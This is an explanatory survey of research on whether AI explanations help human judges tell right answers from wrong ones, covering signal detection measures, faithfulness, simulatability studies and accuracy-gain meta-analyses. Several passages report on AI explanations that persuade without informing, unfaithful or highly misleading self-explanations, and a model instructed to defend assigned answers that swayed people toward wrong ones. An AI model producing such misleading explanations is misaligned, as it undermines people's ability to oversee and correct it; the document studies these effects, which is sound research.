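# Measuring whether an AI explanation helps a human judge decide

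## What does it mean for an explanation to inform a judge?

AI systems often give answers that users cannot check, and they often give reasons for them. In research on this subject, an *explanation* is anything a person sees alongside an AI answer that accounts for it or argues for it. For systems that classify texts or images, it may be highlighted words, a heat map or a few similar cases. Language models write their explanations in prose, either as a rationale composed after the answer or as a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model generates before it answers.

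Explanations have several uses, from debugging a model to satisfying a regulator. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes one use as giving the user a better sense of whether the system's decision is likely to be correct. Laws and ethical guidelines that call for human oversight of AI rely on people being able to make this judgment. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that such oversight works only if people reliably detect a system's errors. Whether explanations help them do so depends on the people as much as on the model, and researchers measure it in several ways.

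### A problem the judge cannot solve

Suppose a high-school graduate is given a question from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. It asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2 and offers four options. She knows what an integral is but cannot work this one out. An AI system has chosen option A, π²/4 − 2. In the accompanying rationale, a symmetry trick removes eˣ from the denominator because x² cos x has the same value at x and −x, and integration by parts then gives the answer. She has to say whether the answer is correct. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave this problem and others like it to people with about her level of schooling.

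Option A is correct, but a rationale for a wrong answer could differ from this one by a single sign. If the integral of x sin x from 0 to π/2 were given as −1 instead of 1, the same steps would lead to π²/4 + 2, which is option B. The two rationales would probably look equally competent to someone who cannot integrate by parts.

The *judge* is the person who must decide. The term comes from psychology experiments on advice-taking, which pair a decision-maker (the judge) with an advisor (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*). The *ground truth* is the correct answer, which the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Nobody disputes the correct answer to an integral, but in other tasks someone has to settle it first. Langer and colleagues point out, for example, that testing whether people can spot unfair AI outputs requires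 choosing what counts as fair.

The *base rate* is the share of the AI's answers shown to the judge that are right. Palod and colleagues fixed it at 50% by showing each participant four right and four wrong answers.

Two rates describe what the judge does. The *right-acceptance rate*, r, is the share of the AI's right answers that she accepts, and the *wrong-acceptance rate*, w, is the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. If the base rate is b, the overall share of answers that she accepts is br + (1 − b)w. Different pairs of rates can give the same overall share. With a base rate of 50%, a judge who accepts 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones accepts 60% overall, and so does a judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

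### Informing and persuading

An explanation *informs* a judge when it makes her decision to accept an answer depend more on whether the answer is right. It *persuades* her when it makes her accept more answers, right or wrong.

Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says that every one appeared before. The participant scores 100%, but so would someone with total amnesia who always says yes, so the score doesn't measure memory. The test must include new faces to distinguish the two. Likewise, an experiment that shows a judge only correct AI answers can't distinguish a judge who recognizes correct answers from one who accepts every answer.

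When the theory is applied to a judge of AI answers, *discrimination* is her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and *response bias* is her general readiness to accept answers, whatever their quality. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of jury instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt, which change a jury's willingness to convict but not its ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Similarly, a purely persuasive explanation makes a judge more willing to accept an answer without making her better at telling whether it is right.

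Several research groups now apply this framework to AI advice, in slightly different ways. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls following correct advice a "hit" and following incorrect advice a "false alarm", and counts only the cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI. Across ten datasets, these people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The exam candidate has no first opinion to abandon, so all her answers count. Langer and colleagues treat a wrong output as the thing to detect. A "hit" can therefore mean accepting a correct answer in one paper and detecting a wrong one in another, which is a reason to prefer the plainer names for the two acceptance rates.

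Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a judge accepts or rejects each answer. The table gives invented counts for when the judge sees the answers alone, with explanation A, and with explanation B.

| What the judge sees | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Right-acceptance rate | Wrong-acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
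| AI answer alone | 48 | 12 | 60% | 60% |
| AI answer with explanation A | 64 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| AI answer with explanation B | 52 | 6 | 65% | 30% |

When the judge sees only the AI's answers, she accepts right and wrong ones at the same rate. Explanation A raises that rate equally for both, so it persuades her without informing her. Explanation B informs her, because with it she accepts slightly more of the right answers and half as many of the wrong ones. She accepts 58 answers in all under B, two fewer than with no explanation, so a ranking based only on how often she follows the AI would put B last. Explanation A still has some value to her, because most of the AI's answers are right and so are most of the extra ones she accepts. Some measures give A credit for this.

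An explanation can make a judge both better at telling right answers from wrong ones and readier to accept answers in general. Both would have happened if her right-acceptance rate rose from 60% to 90% and her wrong-acceptance rate rose from 60% to 70%. A low wrong-acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that an explanation informed her. If a rationale was so muddled that she rejected every answer, the rate would fall to zero, but she wouldn't have learned which answers were right.

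The simplest measure of discrimination is the right-acceptance rate minus the wrong-acceptance rate, but Stanislaw and Todorov list this difference among the scores that mix discrimination with response bias. For example, one imaginary participant in Wixted's memory test says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, a difference of 68 points. Another says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, a difference of 48 points. Under the standard signal detection model, both separate old faces from new about equally well, and the second is just more willing to say "old".

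The conclusions about A and B are the same whichever way discrimination is calculated. Under A, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so there is no discrimination by either calculation. Under B, the hit rate rises while the false-alarm rate falls, which Stanislaw and Todorov note can happen only if the person has become better at separating the two kinds of case.

An explanation seems to inform a judge who cannot solve the problem mostly by containing inconsistencies she can notice. In an experiment on assessing claims, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants reported that a mismatch between the explanation and the evidence helped them spot the AI's errors. Similarly, an exam candidate who cannot do the integral could still notice that a rationale contradicts itself, or that its last line does not match the option chosen.

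Which flaws a judge can catch in an explanation depends on what she knows. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical terms in a medical explanation may convince a lay reader, while a doctor would recognise that the reasoning is flawed. The same text can inform one judge and merely persuade another, so a claim that an explanation is informative is incomplete unless it specifies the judge and the set of answers.

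An explanation can persuade people even if nobody intended it to. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, the researchers had not designed the AI explanations to persuade anyone, but participants still grew more confident after reading them, even where the AI's label differed from the reference label.

Jones and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model instructed to defend an assigned answer. When participants received no feedback on who had been right, an assistant with an entirely wrong track record persuaded them 48% of the time and one with an entirely right record 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. So people could learn which assistant to believe when they were told the outcomes, but not from the arguments alone. These figures should not be generalized to every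 explanation, because arguing with an assistant that must defend its answer is harder than reading an ordinary rationale beneath an answer. They do show that a judge can read several arguments from the same source without learning how reliable it is.

### Faithfulness and satisfaction

Much of the literature on explanations concerns a different property, *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and criticize researchers for often conflating the two. A faithful explanation doesn't necessarily inform a judge, or vice versa, because informing depends on how the judge's decisions relate to the ground truth, not on how the explanation relates to the model.

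Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show that better decisions by a user are not evidence that an explanation is faithful to how the model decided. In it, a system highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what its decision rested on. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is incorrect, so the highlights have nothing to do with how it decided. Yet the user finds the content words more convincing, accepts those outputs more often, and does better at the task. Jacovi and Goldberg grant that the case is extreme, but the mechanism is general, since the user's performance will improve whenever plausible-looking explanations tend to accompany correct outputs.

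A faithful explanation can fail to inform a judge. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can reach a wrong answer and still faithfully explain the reasoning behind it. For example, a mathematician reading a faithful record of the exam solution would find the sign error, but the candidate who cannot integrate by parts would miss it.

Researchers disagree about how far usefulness can be separated from faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so practical usefulness depends on faithfulness. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, regard faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for improving human understanding. Taken literally, the first claim is contradicted by the punctuation example, where the user acts on an unfaithful explanation and gains by it. But the concern about safety is valid,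 because she gains only as long as punctuation keeps going with wrong outputs, and she has no way of knowing when that stops. An unfaithful explanation can therefore inform a judge during an experiment but mislead her on later answers. Faithfulness also matters for its own sake in some settings. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a court relies on a prediction of reoffending and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

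Satisfaction is a separate measure, based on what judges report when asked whether an explanation was helpful or how much they trust the system. In the claim-assessment experiment of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated two kinds of explanation as more helpful than no explanation, by about half a standard deviation. They also reported using the explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. Ratings like these describe how people experience a system, which a designer may care about, but they don't measure whether judges' decisions match the ground truth. The judge in the 100-answer example could sincerely report more trust under explanation A than under B.

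The judge could also be mistaken about what she has learned from the explanation. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants most often said yes when they had read a rationale that a separate model wrote afterwards, knowing only the question and the answer.

### The four families of measure

Measures that go beyond self-report fall into four groups. *Simulatability* is how accurately a person can predict a model's outputs, and an explanation is scored by how much it improves those predictions. *Accuracy gain* is the share of correct decisions with the explanation minus the share with the AI answer alone. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when that is the better choice and not otherwise. It is typically measured by counting the judge's responses to right and wrong AI answers separately.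 *Value of information*, which Guo and colleagues apply to explanations, is the increase in expected payoff that an ideal decision-maker gets from seeing a signal before choosing.

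## Does the explanation let the judge predict what the model will do?

Someone who understands how a system works should be able to predict what it will do. In a simulatability test, participants predict a model's output, and a prediction counts as correct when it matches that output, even if the output is wrong. For example, if a model labels an enthusiastic film review as negative, a participant who predicted "negative" is scored as correct.

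### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In *forward simulation*, participants predict the model's output for new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran this test in four phases. Participants first studied 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's prediction but no explanation. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and finally they predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. The score is the change in accuracy from the first round of predictions to the second.

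In *counterfactual simulation*, participants see an input, the model's output for it, and an altered version of the input, and they predict the output for the altered version. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses x for the input, y = M(x) for model M's output, and x′ for the altered input. Each participant predicts M(x′) twice, first from x, y and x′, and then with the explanation e as well. The experimenter compares both predictions with the model's actual output. The *simulatability gain* is the share of correct predictions with the explanation minus the share without it.

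Forward simulation is harder than counterfactual simulation because participants have to learn how the model generally behaves from a few examples and then remember it. Hase and Bansal did not let participants look back at the examples while predicting, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned. A counterfactual test only requires participants to work out how the model treats inputs similar to the one they are looking at.

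### Leaked answers and other shortcuts

An early proposal for forward simulation was to show participants an input with its explanation and ask them to predict the model's output. Many explanations make this trivial because they reveal the output. LIME, for example, approximates a model around one input with a weighted sum of features, and its display includes the model's estimated probability for each class, so participants can read the answer from the display. Written rationales reveal the output even more directly, since they often end by stating the answer.

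Researchers use several methods to keep explanations from revealing the output participants must predict. Hase and Bansal explained one set of examples and tested participants on another. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, had participants guess the model's output before they saw any highlighting, and showed no highlighting in the test phase. In a counterfactual test, the explanation concerns the original input, whose output participants already know, so a rationale that repeats that output tells them nothing new.

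Participants can also predict the model's output well by ignoring the model and solving the task themselves. The model that Hase and Bansal trained on film reviews was right about 81% of the time, so on an ordinary sample of reviews, a participant who labeled every review correctly would have matched the model about 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. In the counterfactual test, they also made sure that half of the alterations left the output unchanged, so repeating the original answer did no better than guessing. They required a prediction for every input, because an explanation that covers only a few easy cases would look good if participants could skip the rest.

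### The case for the measure

The main practical advantage of simulatability is that experimenters can score it without knowing the correct answer. They compare a prediction with what the model did, which is easy to record. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the measure to moral dilemmas in which a car must either continue into one group of pedestrians or swerve into another. These questions have no agreed answer, so an accuracy score would be meaningless, but experimenters can still check whether a model's stated reasons let someone predict its next choice. They may still want correct labels to build a balanced test, as Hase and Bansal did.

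Simulatability also covers answers the judge hasn't seen yet. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would now expect the model to say that penguins can fly too, and so has found a probable failure without asking the question. Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of knowledge lets people judge when to use a system and when they would be trusting it too much. An accurate picture of the model could help a judge with many later answers, which a record of the answers she accepted doesn't cover.

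### Feature highlights and similar cases

Hase and Bansal ran what they describe as the first experiments to isolate the effect of explanations on simulatability. They trained neural networks on two tasks: judging whether a film review excerpt is positive, and judging from a table of personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course gave 2,166 responses.

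The experiments compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the features that mattered most, with weights. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model will very probably make the same prediction. Prototype shows the stored case that the model treats as most similar to the input. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that would flip the prediction. Composite combines all four. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they received explanations. The columns divide the same responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

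| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

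Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level, and both are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on tabular data runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the one for Prototype in counterfactual tests runs from about 1 to 18. Chance alone would make about one of the table's twenty comparisons significant on average. No group took the test twice without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain. The results are better evidence that most of these explanations had no large, dependable effect than that the two with significant gains work.

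One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can help. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and participants had to predict its rating of a garbled version in which "bothers" replaced "sucks". LIME had given only a small negative weight to "sucks" and positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which remained in the new version. With either LIME or Prototype explanations, five of six responses correctly predicted that the rating would stay positive, up from three of six without them. In another case, the model rated a review calling a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was a rule that applied when that word was present. The altered review used "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and gave participants no basis for a prediction.

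Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind the model's output. These ratings did not predict who would succeed. On text, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy between a 2.9-point fall and a 5.2-point rise. A modest relationship is therefore still possible, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge, but participants rated the Composite explanations among the best, and these produced no clear improvement.

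Arora and colleagues asked 173 participants to predict whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake, a distinction people themselves get right only about 60% of the time. The study gave explanations a better chance to help by letting participants edit a review during training and watch the model's prediction, confidence and highlighting change as they typed. Unlike Hase and Bansal, Arora and colleagues also had a separate control group that did the same training without explanations. Participants still predicted the model little better than chance, and no explanation made a significant difference. For a simple word-counting model, accuracy was 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% with them.

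The same participants also edited reviews to make the model less confident in its original label, and one kind of explanation clearly helped them. For a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, some participants saw highlighting together with a list of the words most associated with each label. In the test phase, without this help, they flipped the model's label on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% in the control group. Yet they predicted the labels no better than the control group. They had learned which words affected the model's label but not how all the words in a review combined to determine it. A failed simulation test therefore doesn't prove that people learned nothing about the model from the explanation.

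### Explanations written by language models

A language model's explanation often contains general claims, such as "all birds can fly", that apply to many other questions. Chen and colleagues used this to test explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, the model answered yes/no questions from StrategyQA, which require several facts to answer, and explained each answer. Language models then wrote ten follow-up questions related to each explanation, and three human annotators decided which answer to each follow-up the explanation implied, if any. The annotators could use common sense to fill gaps but had to stick to the explanation wherever it was relevant. The model that had given the explanation then answered the follow-ups.

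The *precision* of an explanation is the share of these inferences that are correct. If annotators can infer an answer to six of the ten follow-ups, and the model gives the inferred answer to five of them, precision is 5/6, or 83%. The other four follow-ups don't count because the explanation implies nothing about them.

An explanation could achieve high precision by applying only to near-copies of the original question. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure *generality*, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs of follow-up questions that the annotators could answer. They calculate similarity from shared words or from numerical representations of the sentences' meaning. If three such follow-ups have pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, generality is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. "Humans do not consume meat" would have higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because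 it applies to a wider range of questions.

On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision did not clearly differ between reasoning written before the answer and justifications written after it. On a second task, in which the models chose the better of two replies to an online post, precision ranged from 85% to 93%, but here GPT-4 replaced the human annotators.

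In one of the failures, the explanation was true but misleading. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it isn't. Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed. Explanations that people found more plausible were no better a guide to the model's behaviour. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, compared with 0.388 between different raters' plausibility scores.

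The measure detects explanations that badly misrepresent the model. When Chen and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But precision has no baseline, because the annotators never guessed the follow-up answers without an explanation. A score of 80% on yes/no questions therefore doesn't show how much of that came from the explanation.

### The 2026 studies of self-explanations

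Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline. They also used StrategyQA and varied how they altered the questions. Language models wrote three sets of follow-up questions. Another four sets drew on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. These replaced a key term with a related one, changed a quantifier ("all" to "some"), added background facts, or reversed an assumption. For example, the model answered no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up was whether they could if someone modified them to match the pins' size, shape and weight.

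Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to seven follow-up questions for each of 50 questions, first without its explanation and then with it. They had to choose yes or no each time and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of the 700 made in each phase. Hong and Roth report no significance test, and a difference this small could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The largest accuracy gain was 6 points, on questions with added background facts, and accuracy fell by 2 points on the follow-ups that GPT-3.5 wrote. On questions with a reversed assumption, participants were right only 40% of the time even with the explanation, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

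Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help people predict a model's answers. Their results from human participants support this only weakly, and show a rise in confidence much more clearly than any rise in accuracy. Participants' comments suggest one reason. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that the model applied again in the follow-up. In other cases, a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer led a participant to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous.

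Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors. The models' gains were far larger than people's, at about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the models, unlike the people, could decline to answer, and a refusal counted as an error. In one typical condition, the explanation raised the weaker model's overall accuracy from 48% to 81%. It raised the share of questions the model answered from 57% to 91%, but raised accuracy on those answers only from 84% to 88%, so most of the gain came from answering more often.

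Mayne and colleagues provide stronger evidence in favour of self-explanations. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most came from real datasets, such as records of heart patients who differ in at most two features. Their predictors were also language models, but these made a prediction for every pair. To compare tasks of different difficulty, Mayne and colleagues divide the simulatability gain by the largest gain possible:

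normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

Much of this gain doesn't depend on the model describing its own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The normalized gain dropped only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. They treat this drop, which appeared in every family, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

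Mayne and colleagues call between 5% and 15% of the explanations highly misleading, meaning that every predictor got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. It chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

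The positive result may not hold for other tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two ordinary Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because their specific, confident claims about the models' behaviour were often false.

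### Predicting an error without recognising it

The exam candidate in the earlier example can already see the answer and has to decide whether to accept it. Being able to predict that answer doesn't tell her whether it is right.

Suppose the AI system always makes the sign error from that example, taking the integral of x sin x from 0 to π/2 to be −1, so it answers π²/4 + 2. The candidate reads a rationale containing this step, then sees a new question with 3x² in place of x². Tripling a function triples its integral, so she predicts that the system will answer 3π²/4 + 6, and it does. The correct answer is 3π²/4 − 6. She could score 100% on a simulation test of a hundred such questions while accepting a wrong answer every time.

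People seem able to learn a model's behaviour without learning to catch its errors. Arora and colleagues mention an experiment on apartment prices in which participants could simulate a two-feature model but could not correct its mistakes.

As defenders of simulatability can point out, knowing a model's rule gives the judge something to check. The candidate can't integrate by parts, but she may know that an integral measures the area under a curve. Since x sin x is positive everywhere between 0 and π/2, the area can't be −1. Someone who has learned that the system always uses this value could reject a whole class of its answers, including ones it hasn't given yet. But this check depends on knowledge the candidate already had, and a simulation test can't measure whether she used it, because she scores 100% whether or not she notices the problem.

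Another reply is to change what people predict. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) asked participants to predict whether a system's answer would be *correct*. Each question took two steps to answer, such as one asking for the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded a certain company. The explanation was the system's separate answers to two simpler questions: who the businessman was, and who his mother was. These answers are informative about reliability, because the system got 85% of the simpler questions right when its main answer was right, and 64% when its main answer was wrong.

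Fifty people judged 100 answers, half of them correct. They were right 58.2% of the time when they saw only the question and the answer, and 63.5% of the time when they also saw the simpler questions with the system's answers. Showing the simpler questions without the answers didn't help. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that the full explanation helped participants reject wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from roughly 67% to 55%, while the share of right answers they accepted stayed at about 83%. This version of the test loses the advantage of not needing ground truth, because Xie and colleagues had to check by hand whether each of the system's answers was right.

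## Does the explanation make the judge's decisions more accurate?

Judges usually want to end up with the correct answer, so many researchers score explanations by *accuracy gain*, the increase in correct decisions when judges see the explanation as well as the AI's answer. In the invented example of 100 answers, the judge decides correctly when she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. She makes 56 correct decisions when she sees only the answers, 68 with explanation A and 66 with explanation B. The accuracy gain is 12 points for A and 10 for B, so A scores higher even though it only persuades her.

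In many experiments, participants choose an answer themselves instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's. If they disagree with a wrong AI answer, they still have to find the right one. Let b be the base rate and r the right-acceptance rate, as before, and let c be the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants replace with the correct answer. Then

accuracy = br + (1 − b)c

When there are only two options, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one, so c equals 1 − w. On a four-option question, c can be much lower than 1 − w, because someone who rejects the AI's wrong option may pick another wrong one. How much r and c each affect accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right 84% of the time, a one-point rise in r adds 0.84 points to accuracy, while a one-point rise in c adds 0.16.

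### Four figures to compare

A complete experiment measures the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's answer, and the person with both the answer and the explanation. The accuracy gain is the difference between the last two. Comparing people who see explanations with people working alone measures the combined effect of the answer and the explanation.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) collects earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help. In three of them, whether explanations seem to help depends on which conditions are compared.

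| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI answer and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting deceptive hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition prediction | 46% | 75% | 74% |

On the hotel reviews, people with the AI and its explanations did 23.5 points better than people working alone, but 12.4 points worse than the AI alone. The first comparison suggests adopting the system, and the second suggests leaving the decision entirely to it. Neither comparison shows how much the explanations contributed, because neither includes people who saw only the AI's answer.

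*Complementary performance* means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Bansal and colleagues argue that a rational developer would deploy a human-AI team only if it improved on what was already available. But when the AI can't decide alone for legal, ethical or safety reasons, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, accept the person alone as a sensible baseline. They call an improvement on that baseline *human augmentation*, and they call complementary performance *human-AI synergy*.

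The potential for complementary performance depends on whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases, so a team that always sided with whichever was right would score 96%. If they err in the same cases, that team would score 80%. When the AI is far more accurate than the person, the person may have few AI errors to correct, and Bansal and colleagues suggest this is one reason the earlier experiments found no complementary performance.

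### An experiment with evenly matched partners

Bansal and colleagues therefore set up tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Crowd workers in the United States judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI, built on the early language model RoBERTa, would score 84% on each set. It scored 65% on the LSAT questions.

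Each condition had about 100 participants. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups saw explanations as well:

- *Explain-Top-1* supported only the AI's answer.
- *Explain-Top-2* also supported the answer the AI considered second most likely.
- *Adaptive* supported only the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and both answers when its confidence was low.

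For the reviews, the explanations highlighted words selected using LIME, and one extra group saw Adaptive explanations with phrases a researcher had picked by hand. For the LSAT, the explanations were short written arguments. A researcher condensed the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and wrote new ones in the same style for the other options. After each item, participants learned whether they had been right. Those judging reviews could earn an extra bonus by scoring above 90%, which was higher than they could score by copying the AI.

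The results for beer reviews include all four figures:

| Who decides | Accuracy | Difference made by adding Explain-Top-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 82% | +6 points |
| AI alone | 84% | +4 points |
| Person with AI answer and confidence | 89% | −1 point |
| Person with AI answer, confidence and Explain-Top-1 | 88% | |

The groups with and without explanations both did better than the person or the AI alone, and the one-point difference between the two groups is not statistically significant. The other tasks produced the same pattern. Every group that worked with the AI achieved complementary performance, and no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. The hand-picked phrases made no significant difference either.

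This is a stricter test than the usual accuracy gain, because the baseline included the AI's confidence. On both sets of reviews, the AI made eight errors, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. A participant who read those 25 carefully and followed the AI on the rest could have caught nearly all its errors without any explanation. An explanation that adds nothing to such an informative measure of confidence might still help people who see only the AI's answer.

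The groups' overall accuracy was similar, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw Explain-Top-1 were more accurate than the confidence group when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, though other researchers have since reanalysed the data.

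Book reviews were an exception, with Explain-Top-1 improving accuracy by 5% over the confidence group when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so the AI's mistakes were probably obvious. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. One participant reported taking its advice for a few rounds and stopping after two wrong answers. The AI also helped less on this task, raising accuracy by 2.2% relative to people working alone, compared with 20.1% on the LSAT.

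People liked some explanations that did not help them. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked Adaptive explanations rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They report 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each effect size is the result of one comparison, so an experiment with several conditions or measures contributes more than one. Papers that cite their work describe its size differently. Guo and colleagues, for example, refer to 370 studies.

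Vaccaro and colleagues combined scores on different scales using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI teams did better than the person alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give explanations less attention. But this finding is weaker evidence than a direct measurement of accuracy gain, because the analysis pools conditions that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Explanations could also help in some settings and harm in others, leaving no average effect.

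Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better alone, the team outperformed both partners by 0.46 on average, and when the AI was better alone, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on several tasks. People scored 55% alone at detecting fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI's help. At classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, the team is least likely to outperform the AI alone when the judge cannot solve the problem herself.

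Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found a possible reason for the disappointing results. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31. When they had both, teams did better by 0.30, but this estimate is based on 24 effect sizes and has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so other differences between them could be responsible. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback, and their participants achieved complementary performance, but they did equally well without explanations, so a good team result in a study with explanations doesn't show that the explanations produced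 it.

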